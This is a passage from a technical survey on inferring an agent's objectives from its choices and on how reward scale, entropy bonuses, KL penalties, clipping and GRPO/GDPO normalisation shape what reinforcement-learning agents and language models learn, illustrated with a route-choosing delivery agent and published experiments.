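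*The Weights can be Harmful* (2022) compared four rescaling methods on software engineering problems and found that none was generally best. One replaces a value v with v/(v + 1), which maps costs between 14.64 and 122.46 to values between 0.94 and 0.99, so large differences in cost barely affect the total.

### Objectives that move together

Suppose the agent also cares about quietness, and every route's quietness figure equals its safety figure. The score is then w₁ × speed + (w₂ + w₃) × safety, so the last two weights affect the choice only through their sum. An agent that ignores quietness, with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on speed, safety and quietness, behaves exactly like one that ignores safety, with weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5). This is the same problem as the hill road, and the observer needs a route that is safe but noisy to tell the two agents apart.

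When two objectives conflict, behaviour may not reveal how much weight an agent gives each one. If every extra unit of speed uses one unit of battery charge, the agent's choices depend only on the difference between its weights on speed and on saving charge. An agent with a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.2 on saving charge makes the same choices as one with 0.4 on speed and none on saving charge, provided their other weights are the same. An agent that seems mildly interested in speed may therefore have a strong interest in it, partly offset by an interest in saving charge.

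A change to the weights cannot be detected from behaviour if it adds the same amount to the score of every available policy. The simplest example is an objective that has the same value everywhere, because the agent would behave the same way whatever its weight.

Correlation can also mislead a program that learns a reward function from people's comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined "distractor" features, which have no effect on the true reward but may be correlated with it. With distractors, the agents trained on the learned reward ended up in situations much less like those in the original data. Correlations from that data may not hold in the new situations.

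### Missing objectives

If the observer's list leaves out an objective, the answer can be wrong, not just vague as it is when two objectives move together. Suppose Balanced has a quietness of 10 and the other two routes have a quietness of 0. An agent with weights of 0.7 on speed, 0.1 on safety and 0.2 on quietness gives Fast a score of 7.2, Balanced 7.6 and Cautious 2.4, so it takes Balanced. An observer who considers only speed and safety will conclude that the trade-off ratio is between 0.6 and 1.67, when it is actually 7.

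*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats incomplete features as a separate version of the inference problem, in which the observer must find the features as well as the reward function. People can also overlook objectives in their own projects. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) imagine a city that trains an agent to control traffic, with total pollution as one of its objectives. A map later shows high pollution around a school, so the city needs two pollution objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places.

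An observer can sometimes tell that its list of objectives is missing one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries cups. A person pushes the arm closer to the table, but distance from the table isn't among the robot's objectives. A standard method would pick whichever of the existing objectives best explained the push. This robot also estimates the inverse temperature β. If the person's pushes look almost random under every set of weights, the estimate is low, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

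They acknowledge that this can fail when the robot's existing objectives explain a push fairly well, because the robot may then attribute the unexplained part to slight noise. Varied pushes help, because each might fit some set of weights even when no single set fits them all.

So far, the observer has known each route's figures. An observer who is free to invent the objectives can explain any single choice, as *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) notes. The observer only has to invent an objective that the chosen option maximises and give it all the weight.

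Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study what a person's comparisons can reveal about objectives whose values are unknown. The person compares two journeys and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the journeys on each objective and on how unevenly those differences are spread across the objectives. Given enough varied comparisons, the answers determine the unweighted sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine the individual objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict.

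When there are three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of them fit the same answers. Suppose one journey beats another by 3 on the first objective and ties on the other two, so the differences are (3, 0, 0). Differences of (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and the same spread, so the model predicts the same answers, even though the journey with the higher total is now worse on one objective.

### Agents that don't use a weighted sum

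An agent may combine its objectives in some way other than a weighted sum. Suppose it judges each route by the lower of the route's two figures, because it wants to avoid doing badly on either objective. It takes Balanced, which scores 7, while Fast and Cautious each score 2. An observer who assumes a weighted sum can explain this choice with any w from 0.375 to 0.625. If a new route then becomes available with a speed of 13 and a safety of 6, the observer will predict a switch using any weight in that range. But the agent stays with Balanced, because the new route scores only 6.

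Over several steps, such an agent can seem inconsistent. Roijers and colleagues describe one that tries to maximise the lower of its two reward totals and must choose between further rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings both totals to 5. If it has collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings both to 7. An observer who sees only the present state will see the agent act differently in the same situation, and may think the variation is noise when the agent is following a sensible rule.

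Other rules can select options that no weighted sum would. The Tchebycheff rule picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. Here the ideal point is a speed and a safety of 10. With weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety, Riverside's weighted shortfalls are 1.5 for speed and 1.4 for safety, so its largest is 1.5. The largest is 2.1 for Balanced, 2.4 for Cautious and 5.6 for Fast, so the agent takes Riverside. A weighted sum with the same weights would select Cautious. We therefore can't tell what an agent values from the weights 0.3 and 0.7 unless we also know the rule that uses them.

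The best policy can also depend on whether the agent cares about each outcome or about the average. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer either tolerates occasional lateness or fines every late arrival. In the delivery example, a customer might want the fastest service with a safety of at least 8. If that minimum applies to the average over many trips, the mixture of Balanced and Cautious is better than Riverside. If it applies to every trip, the mixture fails on five days out of eight and Riverside is the best choice. With a weighted sum, the same policy is best in both cases.

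An agent may also rank its objectives strictly instead of weighting them. The planner that Hajieghrary and colleagues studied puts safety rules before traffic laws and traffic laws before comfort, and no gain in a lower tier can justify a loss in a higher one. Engineers often approximate such a ranking with very unequal weights, such as 100, 10 and 1. But in simulated driving, the weights calibrated to reproduce the ranking were nearly equal across the tiers in nine of the eleven types of situation tested, so even a correct set of weights would be a poor guide to the planner's priorities. No single set of weights remained valid at all the sampled moments of a drive, so an observer who fitted a weighted sum would have to keep revising it, even though the priorities never changed.

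## When does reward scale change what a trained agent learns?

Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but training may not end at that policy. Programmers often add terms to what the agent maximises, and these terms don't grow with the reward. Training also changes the agent in steps and stops after a limited time, and larger rewards can make the steps larger. Some algorithms rescale the rewards or the steps automatically, so the multiplier has little effect.

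### Bonuses for randomness

An agent that settles on one route early may never discover that another is better. Many algorithms therefore pay the agent for being unpredictable. They measure this by *entropy*, H = −Σ π log π, which is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if it takes every action equally often. For a single choice between routes with scores Vᵢ, the agent picks the probabilities πᵢ that maximise

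$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i V_i + \alpha H(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i\,(V_i - \alpha \log \pi_i)$$

The number α, called the temperature, is the value of one unit of entropy. To find the best probabilities, let pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ/α)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the pᵢ add up to one. Then Vᵢ = α log pᵢ + α log Z, and substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{p_i}$$

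The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. The best policy is therefore π = p, which makes each route's probability proportional to exp(Vᵢ/α).

This is the formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1/α, but this agent isn't making mistakes. It varies its route because the bonus makes doing so worthwhile. Multiplying the rewards by c changes the exponent to cVᵢ/α, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c. With weights of (0.5, 0.5) and α = 1, the delivery agent behaves as follows.

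| Rewards multiplied by | Fast | Balanced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.2% | 35.6% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The same formula holds in a task with many steps, but the value of an action then includes the entropy bonuses the agent expects to receive later. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) also states that exploration depends on the ratio of temperature to reward scale, not on either alone.

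### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually start from a model that can already write. They often add a penalty for moving away from this *reference model*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain why this is common when the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgements. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the language model close to such text. The quantity to maximise is

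$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i R_i - \lambda \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation is the same as before, with pᵢ = π_ref,i exp(Rᵢ/λ)/Z, and the optimum is

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp(R_i/\lambda)$$

The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model picks every option equally often.

Reward and penalty enter this formula only through R/λ, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because here we doubled only the reward. Doubling the penalty as well would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

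Suppose the delivery agent starts from a reference policy that takes Fast on 80% of trips, Balanced on 15% and Cautious on 5%.

| Route | Score | Reference | λ = 1 | Rewards doubled, or λ = 0.5 | Rewards × 10, or λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 80% | 63.6% | 40.9% | 0.02% |
| Balanced | 7 | 15% | 32.4% | 56.6% | 99.97% |
| Cautious | 6 | 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |

With a reference policy, doubling the rewards changes the agent's most common route from Fast to Balanced. The effect of reward scale might therefore be visible even if the agent always took its most likely route after training. It would not be visible with only an entropy bonus, because Balanced is then the most common route at every scale.

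In the table, Fast and Cautious have the same score, but the agent takes Fast 16 times as often in every column because the reference policy did. An observer who didn't know about the reference policy would wrongly conclude that the agent valued Fast more highly.

When a program can check answers directly, as in mathematics, developers often drop the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues drop it because there is no reward model to become inaccurate. Without the penalty, reward scale can affect the result only through the training process itself.

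### Larger rewards, larger steps

Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's probabilities after each trial. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a preference number for each route and picks a route with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. If all three routes start out equally likely, the first trip raises the chosen route's preference, relative to the others, by the reward times the learning rate.

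With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that happens to take Fast first, and receives 6, raises the probability of Fast from 33% to 48%. If we multiply the rewards by ten, the probability rises to 99.5%, and the agent has only about a 1 in 400 chance of trying Balanced on its next trip. Every further trip on Fast raises its probability further, so the agent may take the worse route for a very long time. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 would bring the probability after the first trip back to 48%, because for this method multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c.

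Most neural networks learn with optimisers that partly remove the effect of reward scale on step size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes how optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop divide each component of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, so does the divisor, and the step stays the same. But this works only if the whole gradient grows with the reward, and the part that comes from an entropy bonus or a KL penalty doesn't. The divisor also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. If the rewards are tiny enough, this constant dominates and the steps shrink.

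Many algorithms also train a network to predict returns, and multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the network's targets by c. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that, under plain gradient descent, doubling the targets doubles the update to the last layer, because that update is proportional to the prediction error. The update to the earlier layers quadruples, because it is proportional to the error times the last layer's weights, and both double.

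Reward scale can also affect other parts of the network's training. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (2018) notes that this penalty can be negligible or larger than the prediction error, depending on the size of the rewards. *ANS* (2018) studied networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input. A unit that outputs zero for every input stops learning. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with a reward scale of 0.5 tended to have more of these dead units than those trained with larger scales, and the agent never reached a satisfactory solution at that scale.

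### Clipping

Reward clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. DQN, the program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games in 2015, used clipping so that the same settings would work for every game. Clipping can change which policy is best, unlike multiplying every reward by the same positive number. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 to 1,600, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. After clipping, each is worth 1, so the agent has no reason to favour ghosts.

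Clipping also makes the optimal policy depend on scale. If we multiplied the scores by 0.0005 before clipping, a 1,600-point ghost would be worth 0.8 and a 10-point pellet 0.005, and clipping would change neither.

An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it earns. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, so the results tend to be good.

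### Experiments with games and simulated robots

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping without losing its benefits. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the prediction targets and uses them to rescale the targets for training. When the mean or standard deviation changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same.

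"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" measured the typical gradient size in each of 57 Atari games when training Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. Without reward clipping, the sizes differed by a factor of more than a million across 95% of the games, so no single learning rate could suit them all. With clipping, the factor was almost 10,000, and with Pop-Art instead of clipping, it was under 100.

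Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score favoured Pop-Art by only 0.4%, but the agents behaved differently. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In *Time Pilot*, it attacked the mothership directly, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Clipping caused these differences by changing the reward function, so the evidence about scale is the spread of gradient sizes rather than the agents' behaviour.

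Scale matters more when one agent has to learn every game, because games with large scores produce large updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. With unclipped rewards, its median score was 101% of the human level with Pop-Art and close to 0% without it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested different reward multipliers. They trained two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, using DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements, with five runs per setting. The multiplier often had a large but inconsistent effect. In one HalfCheetah example, multipliers below 0.01 prevented the agent from learning, while 1 or 10 often worked well. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, changed the pattern. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign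 that the effect came from the use of deep networks and gradients, as one would expect if the multiplier leaves the task itself unchanged.

Five runs is a small sample. The same researchers ran another algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found that the groups' averages differed significantly. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) tested DDPG on the same two robots and found that rescaling the rewards didn't improve its performance. The failures at very small multipliers are easier to trust than any claim about which multiplier is best.

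The clearest results come from an algorithm with an entropy bonus. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) fixed the temperature at 1 and varied the reward scale on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the robot acted almost uniformly at random and failed to make use of the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it had stopped exploring. The formula for the optimum predicts the near-random behaviour under small rewards. Under large rewards, it predicts that the robot will choose the best actions almost every time, so the poor solution was a failure of learning.

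Haarnoja and colleagues found that reward scale was the only setting they needed to tune for each task. They used a scale of 5 for four robots, and scales of 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

Standard algorithms can still be sensitive to reward scale. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested several algorithms on Catch, a simple game of moving a paddle under a falling ball, with the rewards multiplied by different constants. After dividing out the multiplier, scores ran from about 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. A2C, a standard algorithm, scored above 0.99 with ordinary rewards, 0.002 when they were a thousand times larger, and close to zero when they were a thousand times smaller. Adding Pop-Art raised the score with the larger rewards to 0.996 but didn't help with the smaller ones. Disco103, a learning rule discovered by machine, scored at least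 0.8 at every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept resetting the rule's internal memory to zero, it scored that well only at multipliers from 1 to 1,000, so the memory was helping it cope with small rewards.

### How GRPO cancels the scale

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm turns the rewards into *advantages*:

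$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. The standard deviation, std, measures how much the rewards in the group differ. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains that the small constant δ prevents division by zero.

If we multiply every reward by a positive number c and ignore δ, then c cancels:

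$$\frac{c\,r_i - c\,\text{mean}(r)}{c\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, wrong answers get 0, and δ is 0.0001. The table compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant by Liu, Chen and colleagues that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Reward for a correct answer | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct | Dr. GRPO: wrong |
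|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 75 | −25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.000075 | −0.000025 |

The last row shows that GRPO's invariance breaks down when the rewards are about as small as δ.

GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss, not to the reward (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Part I*), so the division rescales the reward but not the penalty. Doubling the reward therefore no longer has the same effect as halving λ. A developer who wants the model to move further from the reference has to lower λ itself.

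### What else the division removes

Because GRPO rescales each prompt's rewards separately, it removes differences in reward scale between prompts too. Suppose a developer gives 10 points for a correct answer to an important question and 1 point for a correct answer to any other question. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a multiplier shared by all answers to a prompt scales the rewards and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels out and the extra points don't affect the advantages.

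GRPO replaces the developer's weighting with its own. If four of eight answers are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong count for more than they otherwise would. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update before GRPO divides by it. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so it learns most from questions on which the answers split evenly, while GRPO evens this out.

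GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can also amplify noise. Reward models score answers on a continuous scale, and the scores for several similar answers may differ only by noise. The division makes these differences as large as real ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when rewards were noisy in this way, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

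Making a reward small doesn't prevent this. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with a tiny extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the attempts differed almost only in this extra reward, and the division cancelled its small coefficient. The resulting advantages reached magnitudes between 5 and 9. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar problems arise when several full-sized rewards are added together.

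### Removing the division

Without the division, advantages grow in proportion to rewards, so the reward scale again acts like a learning rate, and its ratio to any KL penalty matters. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that large rewards may then make gradients explode and small ones may slow learning.

Reward scale is often only a minor problem. If a correct answer always earns 1 and a wrong one 0, convention fixes the scale, and an optimiser such as Adam would cancel most of the effect of changing it. Some differences between algorithms are equivalent to a small change of scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO, a method that compares each answer with the average of the others, gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers. With eight answers,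 RLOO's advantages are 14% larger.

A compromise is to subtract the mean reward of each prompt's group but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A multiplier applied to every reward still cancels out, but an important question whose rewards are multiplied by ten keeps that extra weight relative to the others.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this compromise by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measuring their accuracy on six benchmarks. It worked better than dividing by each group's own standard deviation. In a separate test, they started with a method that calculated the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, then removed the standard deviation. Removing it made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all the answers soon became correct and the standard deviation became very small. It made little difference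 on hard problems, where the rewards stayed varied.

In experiments that varied the reward scale, normalising within each group worked well at every scale tested, while normalising over the whole batch gave steadier improvement when the rewards were large. Both methods should cancel a constant multiplier on the rewards, so the difference must come from something else in the training set-up, such as how the rewards for right and wrong answers were defined.

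## Do the weights used in training show up in what the agent does?

A developer who trains a model on several rewards has to choose a weight for each one, called its *nominal weight*. The trained model then makes an *effective trade-off* between the rewards, such as giving up some correct answers to keep its answers short. This trade-off can be very different from the one the nominal weights suggest.

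Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. In an MIT lecture on optimisation, de Weck and Willcox warn that evenly spaced weights don't always give evenly spaced solutions. With the delivery agent, speed weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 select Cautious, Cautious, Balanced, Fast and Fast, so five settings produce only three behaviours. In *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora also find that weights have fundamental deficiencies as a way to state preferences in advance.

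Overlapping rewards are another source of error. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used seven rewards to train models to write programs, including 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. A program that passes every test must also run, compile and have valid syntax, so it earns 0.95 from these four rewards, while a program with invalid syntax earns nothing from them. Someone who looked only at the 0.60 would underestimate how strongly the training favoured working programs.

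### Adding the rewards first

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before GRPO normalises the totals within each prompt's group of answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues showed that this can remove differences between the totals. With two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all lead to the same advantages, −0.707 and 0.707.

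To see why, call the lower total a and the higher one b. Their mean is (a + b)/2, so the two answers lie (b − a)/2 below and above it. The standard deviation, if we divide by G − 1 as this example does, is (b − a)/√2. The higher answer's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{(b-a)/2}{(b-a)/\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707$$

GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt, so the size of the gap between two answers' totals cancels. Totals of (0, 2) are (0, 1) doubled, and totals of (1, 2) are (0, 1) with 1 added to both, so all three pairs are treated the same. Doubling the rewards for every prompt would be harmless, but here each prompt has its own multiplier, so an answer that wins on both rewards gets no more credit than an answer that wins on one.

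Liu and colleagues call this a collapse of the reward signal, but it preserves the relative nominal weights of the rewards. Hu and colleagues point out that all the answers to a prompt share the same divisor. Dividing therefore keeps the direction of the update from that prompt but changes its size, and so changes how much the prompt counts. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, warns that this can distort training when the sizes of the rewards express priorities.

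The multipliers can also change the overall trade-off between objectives. Suppose a model writes 16 wrong answers to a hard question, and the 12 within a length limit each earn a reward of w. The short answers get an advantage of 0.56 and the long ones −1.68, whatever the value of w, because w cancels. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) also covers groups in which every answer is right and a secondary reward for diverse answers supplies all the variation in reward. Lowering the weight on length therefore reduces the pressure to be brief on questions that get both right and wrong answers, but not on other questions.

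Those questions change with the model's ability. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO's effective reward as a reweighting that depends on the current network, so it changes during training even if the developer keeps the objective weights fixed.

### Normalising each reward separately

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

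$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

It then normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The table gives the advantage of the better answer in the two-answer example.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
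| 0 and 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.707 | 1 | 1.414 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

GDPO gives more credit for earning both rewards. It can't separate three answers whose first rewards are (1, 1, 0) and whose second rewards are (0, 0, 1), though Liu and colleagues say it can. Each answer's two rewards add up to 1, so the normalised rewards cancel and every advantage is zero, as it is under GRPO.

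GDPO also changes what the weights mean. The formula multiplies reward k by w_k/std(r_k), so a reward that varies little within a group counts for more. Suppose 8 of a model's 16 answers are correct and 15 are within the length limit. The standard deviation for length is about half that for correctness. With equal nominal weights, breaking the limit then lowers an answer's advantage about twice as much as being wrong. Within a single prompt, GRPO follows the nominal weights more closely than GDPO does.

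*MO-GRPO* (2025), an earlier method that adjusts each reward according to its variance, has the related property that multiplying any one reward by a positive number does not change the advantages. If a developer offers 10 points for correctness and 1 for good formatting, the normalisation removes that difference. To keep it, the developer has to apply the weights after normalisation.

Liu and colleagues first compared the algorithms on tool calling, where a model has to issue correctly formatted commands to other software. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged the results over five runs.

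| Algorithm | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The two versions of GRPO added up the same rewards with the same weights, but the model learned the format under only one of them, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the weights.

They also trained three models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the smallest model answered 29.4% of questions correctly after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. It also gave fewer over-long answers with GDPO. On some easier tests, the larger models did about equally well with either algorithm. On programming tasks with three rewards, the pass rates were within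 a percentage point of each other, but the models trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long answers.

### Cutting the weight on length

Liu and colleagues then tested whether changing the weights had the effect a developer would expect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, using a weight of 1 on correctness and 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 on length. They repeated the test with a *conditioned reward*, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is also correct. The table shows the share of AIME answers that were over-long, which was 85.6% before training.

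| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference to how often the model exceeded the length limit, and under both algorithms it did so slightly less often at 0.5 than at 0.75. The test has 30 questions with 16 answers each, so a change of 0.4 percentage points is about two answers. Only the cut to 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then the model kept to the limit at least 95% of the time. Under GRPO, the weight also affected accuracy, which rose by about a percentage point with each cut, from 50.2% to 53.3%.

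The conditioned reward made the model much less strict about length. With GDPO and equal weights, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model scored before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights also become more predictable. Each cut in the weight substantially increased over-long answers under GRPO, but under GDPO nearly all of the increase came with the first cut, and going from 0.75 to 0.25 added less than a point.

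### Why did the weight matter so little?

One possible explanation is a wide weight region. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q_long if it ignores the limit and q_short if it respects it. With the ordinary reward, the short answer has the higher expected total whenever

$$w > q_{\text{long}} - q_{\text{short}}$$

The best behaviour under weights of 1 and 0.5 therefore differs only on questions where brevity lowers accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, which are probably rare. A weight of 0.25 also changes the best behaviour where brevity lowers accuracy by between 25 and 50 points, which would fit the small rise at the bottom of the table. Better training wouldn't remove this insensitivity, because it is a property of the best policy.

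Conditioning makes the weights easier to see, but it also changes the reward function, and with it the weight above which a short answer is better. Under the conditioned reward, a short answer has an expected total of q_short(1 + w), so it is better only if w > q_long/q_short − 1. If brevity cuts the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 15%, the ordinary reward favours the short answer at any weight above 0.15, while the conditioned reward favours it only at weights above 1.

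Liu and colleagues prefer another explanation, which is that brevity is easier to learn. When they trained a smaller version of the model, both algorithms reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell at first and recovered later. If this is the reason, the effect of a weight depends partly on when training stops. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports a similar difference with a method that adjusts the weights during training. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing.

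Which reward is easier to earn depends on the task. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that a format reward may reach its ceiling early in training and overwhelm the accuracy reward. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite order in tool calling. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the model learned the format only after that.

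Normalisation could also be responsible, since it changes the effective weights. GRPO cancels the length weight on questions where the answers are all right or all wrong. In the GDPO example with 15 short answers out of 16, a nominal weight of 0.25 on length acts like a weight of about 0.5. But the two algorithms distort the weights in different ways and gave much the same flat pattern, so GRPO's cancellation can't fully explain it. Varying the weights without any normalisation would be a more direct test, but Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's division only in the tool-calling task, with equal weights. All three explanations could be partly right, and this experiment can't separate them.

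### Results from other tasks

An image-captioning experiment gives some independent support. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used GDPO's separate normalisation with rewards for precision (the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something visible), coverage and good writing. They varied the weight on precision and kept the other two at 0.3. The table shows each score's change, in points, from the model before training.

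| Weight on precision | Correctness and completeness | Usefulness for answering questions | Head-to-head preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1 | +3.6 | +20.2 |
| 0.1 | +7.5 | +5.0 | +30.2 |
| 0.2 | +9.5 | +4.9 | +28.2 |
| 0.3 | +8.7 | +5.0 | +22.0 |
| 0.4 | +8.8 | +5.3 | +24.0 |

Including the precision reward made a large difference to the first score, but raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.4 hardly changed either of the first two scores. The preference score changed more. With ordinary GRPO in place of the separate normalisation, the model did worse on all three measures than it had before training.

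Ye and colleagues also prove that, if the other answers are fixed, an answer's advantage under GRPO depends only on the weighted total of its rewards. They present this as a general form of the collapse, but any method that adds up the rewards first has this property, with or without the division. A developer who chooses a weighted sum has already decided that two captions with the same total are equally good.

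GDPO's advantage over GRPO is less certain. In He and colleagues' tool-calling tests, GDPO did better with a model of 1.5 billion parameters (33.8% against 32.6%) but worse with one of 3 billion (35.6% against 36.3%). They attribute this to rewards that the model has nearly mastered. In their example, separate normalisation turns meaningless fluctuations of 0.05 in such a reward into advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a real difference in the other reward, and the wrong answer ranks highest.

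SAW weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. Developers can multiply this by their own priority weights. Adding SAW to GDPO gave the best overall accuracy at both model sizes, though the gain for the smaller model was only 0.2 points. SAW's effective weights change at every step by design, and the developer's weights are only one factor in them.

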